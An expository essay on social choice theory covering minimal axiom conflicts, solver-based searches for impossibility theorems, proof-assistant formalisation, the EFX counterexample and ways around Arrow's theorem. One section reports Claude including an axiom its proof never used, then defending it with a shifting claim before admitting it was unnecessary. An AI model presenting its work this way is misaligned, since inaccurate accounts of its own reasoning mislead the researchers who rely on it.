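Giving up Continuity and Minimal Aggregation has worse consequences. Every rule that meets Strong Pareto and Hammond Equity ranks an outcome with one person at 2.001 and a million people at 3 above an outcome with that person at 2 and the million at 1,000. A gain of 0.001 for one person outweighs a loss of 997 for each of a million others. This is the standard complaint against leximin and maximin, and d'Aspremont and Gevers report it too. The ranking is also fragile, because it reverses if the 0.001 turns out to be a measurement error. If we add Anonymity, leximin is the only rule left. Hammond showed this in 1976, and *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) restates it for any number of people.

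If we give up Strong Pareto and Minimal Aggregation instead, every remaining rule ranks (1, 0) at least as high as (100, 0), so raising Ann from 1 to 100 while Bob stays at 0 is never an improvement. Maximin at least ranks the two equally. Bosmans and Ooghe give an example of another rule that meets Continuity and Hammond Equity. It ranks outcomes higher the smaller the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, so it ranks (0, 0) above (5, 6).

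Adding Weak Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if everyone is better off, excludes that rule and leaves only maximin. Suppose the lowest level is 3 in x and 2 in y. If we raise someone who has 2 in y to 2.1, and everyone else to a level above anyone's in y, say 1,000, the result is better than y by Weak Pareto. We then apply Hammond Equity to the others one at a time, lowering each to 2.9 while the worst-off person rises in small steps to 2.2. The result is at least as good as the profile before it, and x is better still, because everyone in x has at least 3. So x is better than y, as maximin requires. If the lowest levels in x and y are equal, adding a tiny amount to everyone in x makes it better than y and subtracting a tiny amount makes it worse, so by Continuity the two are equally good.

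For someone content with Weak Pareto, the only conflict left is therefore between Hammond Equity and Minimal Aggregation. Maximin and utilitarianism both satisfy Weak Pareto and Continuity, but maximin also satisfies Hammond Equity, while utilitarianism satisfies Minimal Aggregation. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, find similar common ground when the two theories are used to choose a best option instead of ranking them all. Both satisfy Anonymity, Continuity and a requirement to choose an option that is best for everyone whenever there is one.

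### Errors to watch for

We can easily mistake a conflict for a minimal one. Strong Pareto, Hammond Equity and Minimal Aggregation contradict each other, but the contradiction remains without Strong Pareto. If we listed these three as a minimal conflict, we would wrongly conclude that removing Strong Pareto makes the remaining axioms consistent. To avoid this mistake, we should drop each axiom in turn and find a witness for the rest. It is especially likely when some axioms in a list imply others. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) used such a list, and some of the impossibilities it found are direct consequences of others.

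Missing a conflict can put an incompatible set on the list. Someone who noticed only the clash between Hammond Equity, Strong Pareto and Continuity would think that removing any one of the three was enough, and so would list Strong Pareto, Hammond Equity and Minimal Aggregation as compatible. They would notice the problem when they looked for a witness, a rule that satisfies every axiom in the set, because leximin, the obvious candidate, fails Minimal Aggregation. Failing to find a witness doesn't prove a conflict, but no set should go on the list without one.

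The witness itself may also fail an axiom. *A characterization of the maximin social ordering* (Miyagishima 2010) states that only maximin satisfies Hammond Equity, Continuity and Weak Pareto. In a footnote, Bosmans and Ooghe object that this is true only of complete rankings, and they offer an incomplete one as a counterexample. It ranks x at least as high as y if the same person is worst off in both and has at least as much in x. Everyone is better off in (5, 6) than in (4, 3), so Weak Pareto requires (5, 6) to be ranked higher. But Ann is worst off in (5, 6) and Bob in (4, 3), so the proposed ranking leaves the pair unranked and violates Weak Pareto. The proof above that only maximin is left doesn't assume completeness, so no other counterexample can work and Miyagishima's claim is correct.

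Finally, a set of axioms can be consistent even though only absurd rules satisfy it. Bosmans and Ooghe state Hammond Equity in a slightly weaker form, which applies only if the gainer ends up strictly below the loser. This form is compatible with Minimal Aggregation. One rule that satisfies both ranks every unequal profile above every perfectly equal one and makes no other distinctions. It ranks (1, 9, 9) above (2, 2, 2). This doesn't violate the weaker axiom, because the last step to (2, 2, 2) would have to end in a tie. Every other rule that satisfies both is also absurd. The weaker axiom makes (1.5, 1.6, 1.6) at least as good as (1, 9, 9), so a rule that ranks (1, 9, 9) above (2, 2, 2) must also rank (1.5, 1.6, 1.6) above (2, 2, 2), though everyone is worse off in it.

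Anonymity and the ordinal restriction are a more extreme case, because for two people the only ranking that satisfies both treats all options as equally good. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove the same result for groups of any size.

### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma

Utilitarianism gives no priority to the worse off, and leximin gives them absolute priority. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne explore whether a theory can give them some priority without making it absolute. The steep rule described above does so, but it still adds up benefits, so tiny gains to enough well-off people outweigh a large loss to the worst-off person.

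Many people find this unacceptable. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him before the match is over, however many people are watching.

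Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, turn this reaction into an axiom, Minimal Non-Aggregation, and examine its consequences. The axiom is much less demanding than Hammond Equity. Under it, a large enough gain for a worst-off person below some poverty level justifies small enough losses for any number of best-off people above some higher level. We can choose the numbers, so suppose that a gain of 2 for someone who stays below 10 justifies a loss of 1 for each of any number of people above 20.

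The other axioms are Weak Pareto, the "at least as good" version of Pigou-Dalton, and replication invariance. Under replication invariance, copying everyone in two outcomes the same number of times doesn't change how the outcomes compare.

We now compare two outcomes for a society of 100 people. In x, Ann has 5 and the other 99 have 30 each. In y, Ann has 4 and the others have 40 each. To show that x must be better, we make 40 copies of y, so that 40 people have 4 each and 3,960 have 40 each.

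1. By Minimal Non-Aggregation, we can raise one of the poor by 2 and lower all the rich by 1, and the result is at least as good.
2. By Pigou-Dalton, we can share that gain equally among the 40 poor people, so that each gains 0.05.
3. After 11 rounds of these two steps, the poor have 4.55 and the rich have 29.
4. In 40 copies of x, the poor have 5 and the rich have 30. Everyone is better off, so by Weak Pareto this is better.
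5. By replication invariance, x is better than y.

A gain of 1 for Ann outweighs a loss of 10 for each of 99 people. With more copies, her gain could be as small as 0.001. Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that, in general, these axioms lead to full priority for the worst off. Rejecting Hammond Equity as too extreme is therefore not enough to avoid its consequences. *Population-Adjusted Egalitarianism* (2018) reaches egalitarian rules from a different premise, that the best-off person should make a limited sacrifice if it helps enough of the worst off.

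To rule out this result, Fleurbaey and Tungodden add an aggregation axiom. They also call it Minimal Aggregation, but it differs from the axiom of that name in the four-axiom example. As Sakamoto restates it, the axiom requires some population size at which, for every starting profile, a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. "Acceptable" means that the new outcome is at least as good as the starting one, so a rule that ranks all outcomes equally satisfies this version.

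No rule satisfies all five axioms, and the conflict is minimal because there is a witness for each set of four.

| Axiom dropped | Witness for the other four |
|---|---|
| Minimal Non-Aggregation | Utilitarianism |
| Minimal Aggregation | Leximin |
| Weak Pareto | Total indifference |
| Replication invariance | The geometric Gini rule |
| Pigou-Dalton | The band rule |

Fleurbaey and Tungodden's geometric Gini rule orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. The band rule divides well-being up to 10 into bands of width 2, each including its upper end. It ranks outcomes by the total number of bands people have climbed and uses total well-being only to break ties. A gain of 2 within this range always lifts someone into a higher band, while from any starting point, a small enough loss leaves them in the same band. But under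 the band rule, a transfer of 0.02 from someone at 4.01 to someone at 2.01 makes the outcome worse, because the giver drops a band and the recipient doesn't climb one.

Dropping replication invariance can let a small gain for one person outweigh large losses for almost everyone else, even though it may look like the least painful option. Sakamoto tests a generalised geometric Gini rule that takes the square root of each person's well-being and makes each weight about 1% smaller than the last. Under this rule, in a population of a million, raising one person from 90 to 100 is worth lowering 999,000 people from 300 to 100.

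In *Whither Social Choice?*, Fleurbaey mentions another way to avoid the clash, which is to limit the size of the population and use a rule with strong inequality aversion. Under the steep rule, more than 10^110 people at 50 would each have to gain 0.001 to outweigh one person's fall from 1 to 0, so the worst-off person is safe from such trade-offs in any real population. But the same rule also justifies lowering seven people from 50 to 2 to raise someone else from 1 to 1.01.

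Sakamoto also shows that giving up replication invariance doesn't help if we want stronger protection for the many. Under his Quantitative Aggregation axiom, a fixed small loss to one person is acceptable in every large enough population if at least a certain number of others each gain a certain larger amount. Say that a loss of 1 is acceptable if ten others gain 2 each. Start with 3 people at 4 and 90 people at 40. Raising the three to 6 and lowering the 90 to 37 is acceptable by Minimal Non-Aggregation, applied once for each poor person. We then apply Quantitative Aggregation nine times, each time taking 1 from a poor person and giving 2 to each of ten rich people. Each poor person loses three times and each rich person gains once, so the poor end up at 3 and the rich at 39. Every step made the outcome at least as good, yet all 93 people are worse off than at the start, which contradicts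 Weak Pareto. The proof uses neither Pigou-Dalton nor replication invariance.

Sakamoto's own solution requires the gains to reach a fixed share of the population instead of a fixed number of people. This axiom, Ratio Aggregation, is compatible with Minimal Non-Aggregation, Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton. His example of a rule that satisfies all five uses a weighted combination of average well-being and the total shortfall of people below a poverty line. With a weight of 0.6 on the average and 0.4 on the shortfall, a unit of well-being for someone below the line counts 3 times as much as for someone above it in a society of 3 people, and 2,001 times as much in a society of 3,000.

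The rule therefore violates replication invariance. Suppose one poor person gains 1 and two better-off people lose 2 each, without anyone crossing the line. This change makes the outcome worse in the society of 3, but better if we copy the society a thousand times and make the same change in every copy. It is hard to see why the presence of other identical groups should matter this much.

The rule also permits large sacrifices by one person when the others gain enough. Sakamoto considers a very large society with a poverty line of 0 and a weight of 0.2 on the shortfall. The rule then ranks an outcome with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above one with that person at 0 and everyone else at 100. He suggests limiting how much any one person's well-being can add to the average term, but then further gains to people already well off would add almost nothing.

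## Searching for clashes by computer

Four axioms have 16 possible combinations, but twenty have about a million. Researchers check lists that long with satisfiability solvers. These programs take a set of statements that can each be true or false, and constraints on them. They either find truth values that meet every constraint or prove that none exist.

### From axioms to true-or-false statements

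In *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters explain the technique with a small voting example. Three voters, Ann, Bob and Cal, each rank three candidates, a, b and c, and a voting rule names one winner. Under the majority criterion, a candidate whom most voters rank first must win. Under strategyproofness, no voter can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

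Each voter has six possible ballots, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible elections. For each election and candidate, we write the statement "this candidate wins this election", which makes 648 statements. Choosing a voting rule means deciding which of these are true, and the axioms limit how we can decide. Suppose the ballots in election 1 are a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b, and election 2 is the same except that Cal votes a-b-c.

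| Requirement | Example of a constraint |
|---|---|
| Every election has a winner | a wins election 1, or b does, or c does |
| No election has two winners | a and b don't both win election 1 |
| Majority criterion | a wins election 2 |
| Strategyproofness | If b wins election 1, a doesn't win election 2 |

The last constraint holds because Cal prefers a to b in election 1 and could turn it into election 2 by changing his ballot. A short script writes out all 12,048 constraints and passes them to the solver.

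If the solver finds a way to meet all the axioms, its answer describes a voting rule that satisfies them. There are about 10^103 possible rules, far too many to try one at a time, so the solver works out what each choice implies. When it reaches a contradiction, it discards every rule that shares the choices responsible. In this example, it finds in well under a second that no rule satisfies all the axioms.

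That report doesn't show why the axioms clash, so a second program cuts the constraints down to a minimal set that still conflicts. Only nine remain, and they concern five elections.

| Election | Ann | Bob | Cal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a-b-c | b-a-c | c-a-b | none possible |
| 2 | a-b-c | b-a-c | a-b-c | a, by majority |
| 3 | a-b-c | b-c-a | c-a-b | b, by elimination |
| 4 | a-b-c | c-a-b | c-a-b | c, by majority |
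| 5 | b-a-c | b-c-a | c-a-b | b, by majority |

In election 3, a can't win, because Bob could switch to his ballot in election 4 and get c, which he prefers. And c can't win, because Ann could switch to her ballot in election 5 and get b. So b wins election 3. In election 1, b can't win, because Cal could switch to his ballot in election 2 and get a. And a and c can't win, because Bob could then switch to his ballot in election 3 and get b, his favourite. So election 1 has no possible winner.

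### From a small case to every larger one

So far this covers only three voters and three candidates. To extend it, we need a separate proof that if a rule meets the axioms with more voters or candidates, we can use it to construct one that meets them with three of each.

This is easy for candidates. Given a rule for four candidates, we apply it to three by adding a fourth whom every voter ranks last. The fourth candidate can't win, because if it did, two voters could switch, one after the other, to ballots with the same favourite, who would then win by majority. The first switch to change the winner would benefit the voter who made it, contradicting strategyproofness.

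Geist and Peters know of no comparable argument for voters here, except by appealing to a more general theorem that already implies the result. Sometimes no such argument can exist, because an impossibility may hold only for odd numbers of voters.

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) introduced this combination of a computer search and a reduction proof. By Arrow's theorem, when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies both unanimity, which requires the group to follow a preference that everyone shares, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tang and Lin prove that if a non-dictatorial rule satisfied both axioms in a larger case, one could remove an option, or make two voters always vote alike, and still have such a rule, so it is enough to check two voters and three options. Even that case has 6^36 possible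 rules, about 10^28, but their program took less than a second to find the only two that satisfy both axioms, which are the dictatorships of the first voter and of the second.

Tang and Lin's program also showed that independence alone excludes nearly every rule. Chatterjee and Sen (2014) report in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* that only 94 of the 10^28 rules satisfy it, and they doubt that anyone would have guessed this without a computer. The standard proof relies heavily on unanimity, so it gives little sense of how much independence excludes by itself.

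Solvers can also find the exact size of election at which axioms begin to clash. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that two axioms conflict when there are four candidates and at least 25 voters. One requires electing any candidate who beats every other head to head, and the other requires that nobody does better by not voting. Geist and Peters recount that a later search proved the clash for 12 voters and found a rule that satisfies both axioms for 11.

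### Geist and Endriss's exhaustive search

Tang and Lin had to prove new reductions for each theorem. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss proved a single reduction that covers a whole class of axioms, which let them test every combination of axioms from a long list.

Their subject is how to rank sets of objects, given a ranking of the objects themselves. A set represents uncertainty, because you will receive one of its members but can't control which and have no probabilities to go by. If we number the objects from 1 upwards, with higher numbers better, {5, 2} gives you either 5 or 2. Dominance means that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Independence means that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object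 to both doesn't reverse the order.

In 1984 Kannai and Peleg proved that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both axioms once there are six objects. Their proof begins by showing that only the best and worst members of a set matter. By dominance, {3, 2, 1} is better than {1}, so by independence {4, 3, 2, 1} is at least as good as {4, 1}. Likewise, {4, 3, 2} is worse than {4}, so {4, 3, 2, 1} is at most as good as {4, 1}. The two are therefore equally good, and the same reasoning works for any set. The contradiction follows in two steps:

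1. Suppose {4} is better than {5, 2}. Adding 1 to both makes {4, 1} at least as good as {5, 2, 1}. Filling in the middle objects makes {4, 3, 2, 1} at least as good as {5, 4, 3, 2, 1}, which violates dominance. So {5, 2} is at least as good as {4}.
2. By dominance {4} is better than {4, 3}, which is better than {3}, so {5, 2} is better than {3}. Adding 6 to both and filling in the middle makes {6, 5, 4, 3, 2} at least as good as {6, 5, 4, 3}. This violates dominance too, because 2 is worse than everything in the second set.

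Six objects form 63 non-empty sets, which one can rank in about 10^97 ways. The solver confirmed the theorem in about five seconds.

Geist and Endriss call their general reduction the Preservation Theorem, and it applies to axioms with a certain logical form. An axiom of this form can apply to all objects and all sets, but if it requires some kind of object to exist, that object must belong to a set already mentioned in the axiom. Such an axiom stays true if we delete an object along with every set that contains it. So if a ranking of seven objects satisfied a group of these axioms, deleting one object would leave a ranking of six that also satisfied them. Therefore, if the axioms clash for six objects, they also clash for seven. The requirement that there be at least three objects doesn't have this form, since deletions can make it false.

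The search covered 20 axioms, including basic ones such as transitivity, and up to eight objects. That makes about 8.4 million problems, which would take roughly 100 days at one second each. Four rules allowed the answer to one problem to settle many others:

- If a set of axioms clashes for some number of objects, it clashes for every larger number.
- If a set of axioms clashes, so does every set that contains it.
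- If a set of axioms is consistent for some number of objects, it is consistent for every smaller number.
- If a set of axioms is consistent, so is every subset of it.

Geist and Endriss began with few objects, because each extra one makes the problems much harder. For each number of objects, they switched every 15 minutes between testing small and large sets of axioms. If a small set clashes, so does every larger set that contains it, and a witness for a large set also shows that all its subsets are consistent. The search took about a day on a single processor core.

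The search found 312,432 inconsistent sets, about 30% of all combinations, which come from 84 minimal impossibilities. Some were already known, including Kannai and Peleg's, and one was trivial because it combined a liking for uncertainty with a dislike of it. Others were new. For example, adding uncertainty aversion to dominance and independence produces a clash with four objects instead of six. Uncertainty aversion is the principle that getting a middling object for certain is better than getting either a better or a worse one without knowing which.

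One of the 84 contradicted a published theorem. In 2000 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu stated that four axioms characterise the min-max rule, which ranks sets by their worst object and breaks ties by their best. The axioms are independence, uncertainty aversion, dominance for sets of one or two objects, and top monotonicity. Under top monotonicity, replacing the better object in a pair with an even better one improves the pair, so {4, 1} is better than {3, 1}.

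With four objects, these axioms contradict each other. Uncertainty aversion implies that {3} is better than {4, 2}, so {3, 1} is at least as good as {4, 2, 1} by independence. Dominance implies that {2, 1} is better than {1}, so {4, 2, 1} is at least as good as {4, 1}, again by independence. Then {3, 1} is at least as good as {4, 1} by transitivity, which violates top monotonicity. Ritxar Arlegi noticed in 2003 that the min-max rule violates independence, but did not notice that every other transitive ranking must also violate at least one of the four axioms.

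The solver also produced a ranking for each case where one of these axioms is dropped. The one it found without dominance puts {1} above {4, 3}, so getting the worst object for certain is better than getting one of the two best. Dropping dominance doesn't require this result, because the solver returns any ranking that meets the constraints, however odd.

### Reading off the maximal compatible sets

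Geist and Endriss list the minimal conflicts but not the maximal compatible sets, which readers can work out from the same results. With 20 axioms, checking whether a consistent set is maximal means looking up at most 20 other sets, each made by adding one axiom to it.

The min-max rule, for example, satisfies 15 of the 20 axioms, including dominance, uncertainty aversion and top monotonicity. It violates independence, three variants of independence, and uncertainty appeal, the opposite of uncertainty aversion. Adding any of these five to the 15 produces one of the 84 conflicts, so the 15 form a maximal compatible set. They include two weak forms of independence. One applies only when we add an object better than everything in both sets, and the other only when we add two objects at once, one better than everything in both sets and one worse. Someone who gives up independence for uncertainty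 aversion can therefore keep these two weak forms. The mirror-image rule, which compares the best objects first, gives another maximal compatible set, with uncertainty appeal in place of uncertainty aversion.

The number of objects matters when using the list of 84 in this way, because each conflict is minimal only at the size where it first appears. One conflict that starts at five objects includes completeness, but at six objects the other axioms clash without it. Someone who relied on the five-object result would wrongly conclude that allowing incomplete rankings always removes the conflict.

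A clash at eight objects holds for every larger number, but a set of axioms that is consistent at eight might clash at nine. Five of the 84 conflicts first appear at eight objects, so more may well appear with nine or more. The min-max set stays consistent beyond eight because its witness works for any number of objects.

Finally, one of the 20 axioms requires a strict ranking of the individual objects. It appears in all 84 conflicts, so removing it makes the other 19 consistent. They all hold if every object, and every set, is treated as equally good. These 19 axioms are also a maximal compatible set, but they avoid the conflicts only by no longer addressing the original problem. Before reading off the maximal compatible sets, we should separate the axioms we might give up from those that define the subject.

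### What a solver can and can't handle

Chatterjee and Sen welcome these methods but have reservations. They find the new proofs of old theorems less interesting than the new theorems, since some existing proofs give more insight. They also think the value of the approach depends on whether a general problem can be reduced to a manageable small one, which is easier when the rules that satisfy the axioms are simple, as dictatorships are. A reduction is harder to prove when the options lie on a line and voters like them less the further they are from a favourite point, because the rules then pick the median of a set containing the voters' favourites and some fixed points. Even without a reduction, they say, small examples can suggest what to look for.

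Their strongest reservation is about problems that aren't finite, such as those involving lotteries, numerical scales or divisible goods. Later work has partly overcome it. Geist and Peters describe a 2016 proof about voting rules that choose by lottery. It used a solver that can reason about inequalities between real numbers. There were still too many possible sets of ballots to search, roughly one million, so the researchers picked a promising one and searched about 10,000 near it.

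For axioms about well-being, a search over finitely many levels can give the wrong answer. Strong Pareto, Hammond Equity and Continuity clash, but if we allowed only whole-number levels from 0 to 10, a solver would find them consistent, because leximin would satisfy all three. With finitely many profiles, a sequence can converge only by settling on one of them, so Continuity excludes nothing. Minimal Aggregation can cause the opposite error, where a clash found on whole numbers disappears when we allow fractions. It requires at least one case of a certain kind, and the only such case might involve levels that the solver leaves out.

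### A fairness axiom that nobody can always meet

In 2026 a solver helped to settle one of the best-known open questions about dividing goods. Suppose several people must share goods that they can't split, such as a house and a car. With two people and one good, whoever misses out will envy the other, so researchers look for conditions weaker than having no envy at all. One is EFX ("envy-free up to any good"), which requires that whenever Ann envies Bob's bundle, removing any single good from it would end her envy. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, proved that three people with eight goods may have no EFX division, but that three people with seven or fewer always have one. Both proofs assume only that extra goods never make a bundle worse.

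For this problem, the solver looked for preferences under which no division is EFX. Finding them would give a counterexample, and proving that there are none would show that an EFX division always exists. The solver proved that one always exists for three people and seven goods. By examining the cases in that proof, the researchers found a counterexample with eight goods, then looked for a more symmetrical one that a person could check.

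In the final version there are two goods of each of the types A, B and C, plus x and y. Ann's favourite pair is an A with y, followed by a B with a C, then an A with x, and Bob and Cal have matching preferences centred on B and C. If only pairs mattered, there would be essentially one EFX division:

| Person | Goods |
|---|---|
| Ann | A, y |
| Bob | B, C, C, x |
| Cal | A, B |

The final step makes the trio B, C and x worth more to Ann than any pair, and does the same for Bob's and Cal's matching trios. Taking one C from Bob's bundle leaves B, C and x, so Ann still envies him and the division is no longer EFX. No new EFX division appears, because every such trio includes x and only one person can have it.

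Akrami and colleagues used Lean, a program for checking proofs, to verify the encoding that turned the question into constraints. People can check the paper's main proofs by hand.

EFX is still useful despite this result. Three people can always meet it if they leave at most one good unassigned, so they give up little by keeping the axiom. If each person values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods, three people can meet EFX with every good assigned. Whether this also holds for four or more people is still an open question.

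### Proofs written in Isabelle and Lean

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Unlike a satisfiability solver, a proof assistant can directly handle infinitely many cases. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) formalised two proofs of Arrow's theorem in Isabelle and discussed gaps found in the literature. Other researchers have since used Isabelle to study the repugnant conclusion.

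Published work is worth checking in this way. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) lists several claims that counterexamples later refuted, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem for more than three candidates. The paper's Lean framework also covers the properties of particular voting methods, so researchers can use it to check that a witness meets an axiom.

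Writing Lean by hand is slow, but language models can now write much of it. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) presents a library for economics and computation in which a model translates research papers into Lean and writes the proofs. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalised papers, 14 of them Garg's own, and almost a million lines of code. It includes tools for social choice, voting and fair division. Formalising each paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Bei and colleagues are building a separate library with the same name, in which a human expert writes the main definitions and a model helps with the proofs.

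### An axiom that does no work

Language models can also propose new impossibility theorems. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude for three. One built on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that no ranking of populations of different sizes meets a short list of plausible conditions. The proposed theorem was that spreading our confidence over several moral theories doesn't avoid this problem. A commenter replied that this was fairly obvious. If the combined view still ranks populations completely and transitively, Arrhenius's theorem applies to it directly.

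The commenter also noticed that Claude had listed an axiom called Agreement that the proof never used. Claude conceded that Agreement played almost no role, then claimed that it ruled out one way of avoiding the impossibility, and finally admitted that the impossibility held without it. A reader who assumed that every listed axiom was needed would think that rejecting Agreement avoided the conflict. Another of Claude's proofs had the same flaw. It was supposed to concern a theory that gives weight to both total welfare and meeting people's most serious complaints, but the result followed from the part about complaints alone.

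Dropping each axiom in turn exposes this mistake. In the voting example, the program that cut the constraints down to nine did this automatically. None of the nine forbids an election from having two winners, so the clash doesn't depend on a ban on two winners. A proof assistant is less likely to catch the mistake, because a theorem with an unnecessary assumption is still true and will pass the check.

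Proof assistants are better at exposing vague axioms. The commenter found that one of Claude's axioms covered populations that differ "by at most some fixed bounded amount", and that Claude had given examples instead of a definition. Any two populations differ by some bounded amount, so the axiom might cover every comparison or only a few. Claude would have had to choose one meaning to write the axiom in a proof assistant such as Lean.

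### From the moral principle to the formula

A machine-checked proof settles whether its formulas contradict each other, but not whether they correctly translate the original statements. Garg reports that most errors in this kind of work occur when someone translates a paper's statements into Lean, a step that Lean can't check. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, also warn that a translation can be provable and still change the meaning of the original. Garg's library therefore collects each paper's definitions and theorems in a short file that people can review without reading the proofs.

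A small mistake in translating an axiom can reverse a result. For example, Hammond Equity no longer clashes with Minimal Aggregation if the gainer must stay strictly below the loser. If a model wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" when translating Hammond Equity, someone could then prove in Lean that the two axioms are consistent, and the proof would be correct but about a different axiom.

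Even when the translation is exact, the formula may not match the moral principle. Under the original definition of EFX, removing any one good that the envious person valued had to end her envy. Akrami and colleagues follow a later convention that also tests goods that add no value to the envied bundle for her. Suppose Ann envies Bob for his car, and he also has a broken umbrella that is worthless to her. Removing the car would end her envy, but removing the umbrella wouldn't, so the division is fair under the original definition and unfair under the later one. Lean can check proofs about either definition, but we have to decide whether a worthless good should affect fairness to choose between them.

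## What each way out of Arrow's theorem costs

Ann, Bob and Cal each rank three options. Ann's ranking is A-B-C, Bob's is B-C-A and Cal's is C-A-B. When they vote on two options at a time, Ann and Cal put A above B, Ann and Bob put B above C, and Bob and Cal put C above A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no option is best. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Arrow's theorem shows that every voting method violates at least one of five plausible conditions, so changing the method doesn't remove the difficulty.

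### The five conditions

Arrow considered rules that turn a preference profile, a list of each person's ordering of the options, into a ranking for society. A preference profile contains nothing about how strong anyone's preferences are or how one person's well-being compares with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

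- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every logically possible preference profile.
- **Social ordering:** society's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if everyone ranks x against y in the same way in two preference profiles, society does too.
- **Nondictatorship:** nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences society always follows.

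If there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two options. With three or more, it can fail social ordering, as in Condorcet's paradox, but it still meets the other four.

### A proof through decisive groups

Le Breton and Weymark outline the standard proof of Arrow's theorem in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (2002). A group is decisive if, for any two options x and y, society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. By Weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until only one person is left.

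We first show that a group that wins one contested comparison wins all of them. Suppose society ranks A above B when everyone in a group prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Now suppose the members rank A-B-C and everyone else puts B first. Society ranks A above B by assumption and B above C by Weak Pareto, so it ranks A above C by transitivity. We assumed nothing about how the others rank A against C, so by independence society ranks A above C whenever all the members do. If instead the members rank C-A-B and everyone else puts A last, the same reasoning shows that society ranks C above B whenever all the members do. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair of options, so the group is decisive.

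Now divide a decisive group of two or more people into Reds and Blues. The Reds rank A-B-C, the Blues rank B-C-A and everyone else ranks C-A-B, as in Condorcet's paradox. The Reds and Blues all prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C.

- If society also ranks A above C, the Reds have won a comparison against everyone else, so they are decisive on their own.
- If it doesn't, C is at least as good as A. Since B is above C, B is above A by transitivity. Only the Blues prefer B to A, so the Blues are decisive on their own.

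Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can keep dividing the decisive group until it has one member, who is a dictator. So if we give up nondictatorship and keep the other axioms, only dictatorships are left, although others may decide between two options when the dictator is indifferent.

### Without Weak Pareto

Without Weak Pareto, society could adopt a fixed ranking, such as one set by tradition, regardless of what people want. It could also have an inverse dictator, whose preferences it always reverses. In 1972 Robert Wilson proved that the other possibilities are hardly better.

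Cato and Sekiguchi (2010), in *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem*, state Wilson's result for rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence. Any such rule divides the options into ranked classes, and everything in a higher class ranks above everything in a lower one, whatever people prefer. Within a class of three or more options, there is a dictator or an inverse dictator, or all the options always tie. Other methods, such as majority voting, are possible only within a class of two options.

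For example, options A and B might form the higher class and C and D the lower one. People could then vote on A against B and on C against D, but A would always rank above C, even if everyone preferred C.

If we require that people's preferences can affect every comparison, all the options must belong to one class, and the rule must have either a dictator or an inverse dictator. Weak Pareto therefore contributes little to the impossibility, since it mainly excludes rules that ignore people's preferences or go against them. Campbell and Kelly's trade-off theorem builds on Wilson's by counting how many comparisons a rule must fix in advance.

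Unanimity sometimes deserves little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree to fight only because they disagree about their chances. But making an exception for such cases doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, which still applies to options whose outcomes everybody knows.

### With weaker forms of transitivity

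Arrow defended transitivity partly by arguing that a choice shouldn't depend on the order in which we consider the options. In 1973 Charles Plott showed that full transitivity isn't needed for this. Society's ranking only has to be complete and quasi-transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z, but ties need not be transitive.

The Pareto extension rule satisfies this weaker requirement. It ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y, and counts the two as tied if neither has unanimous support. If Ann's ranking is C-A-B and Bob's is B-C-A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but C ranks above A.

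Quasi-transitivity blocks the proof at the point where the decisive group splits. If society ranks B above C and counts A and C as tied, it no longer follows that B is better than A. Neither the Reds nor the Blues have to be decisive on their own, so the group may stop shrinking before it reaches one person.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any rule satisfying quasi-transitivity and Arrow's other conditions, except perhaps nondictatorship, is an oligarchy. Society ranks x above y whenever all the oligarchs prefer x to y, and it can't rank y above x if even one of them prefers x to y. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, while the Pareto extension rule makes everyone an oligarch.

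A small oligarchy can disregard everyone outside it. Anonymity prevents this by making everyone an oligarch, but then a single person's objection is enough to stop any change from being ranked as an improvement. A reform that helps a million people and slightly inconveniences one is ranked no better than leaving things as they are. Such a rule is little help with questions of distribution, where almost every change makes somebody worse off.

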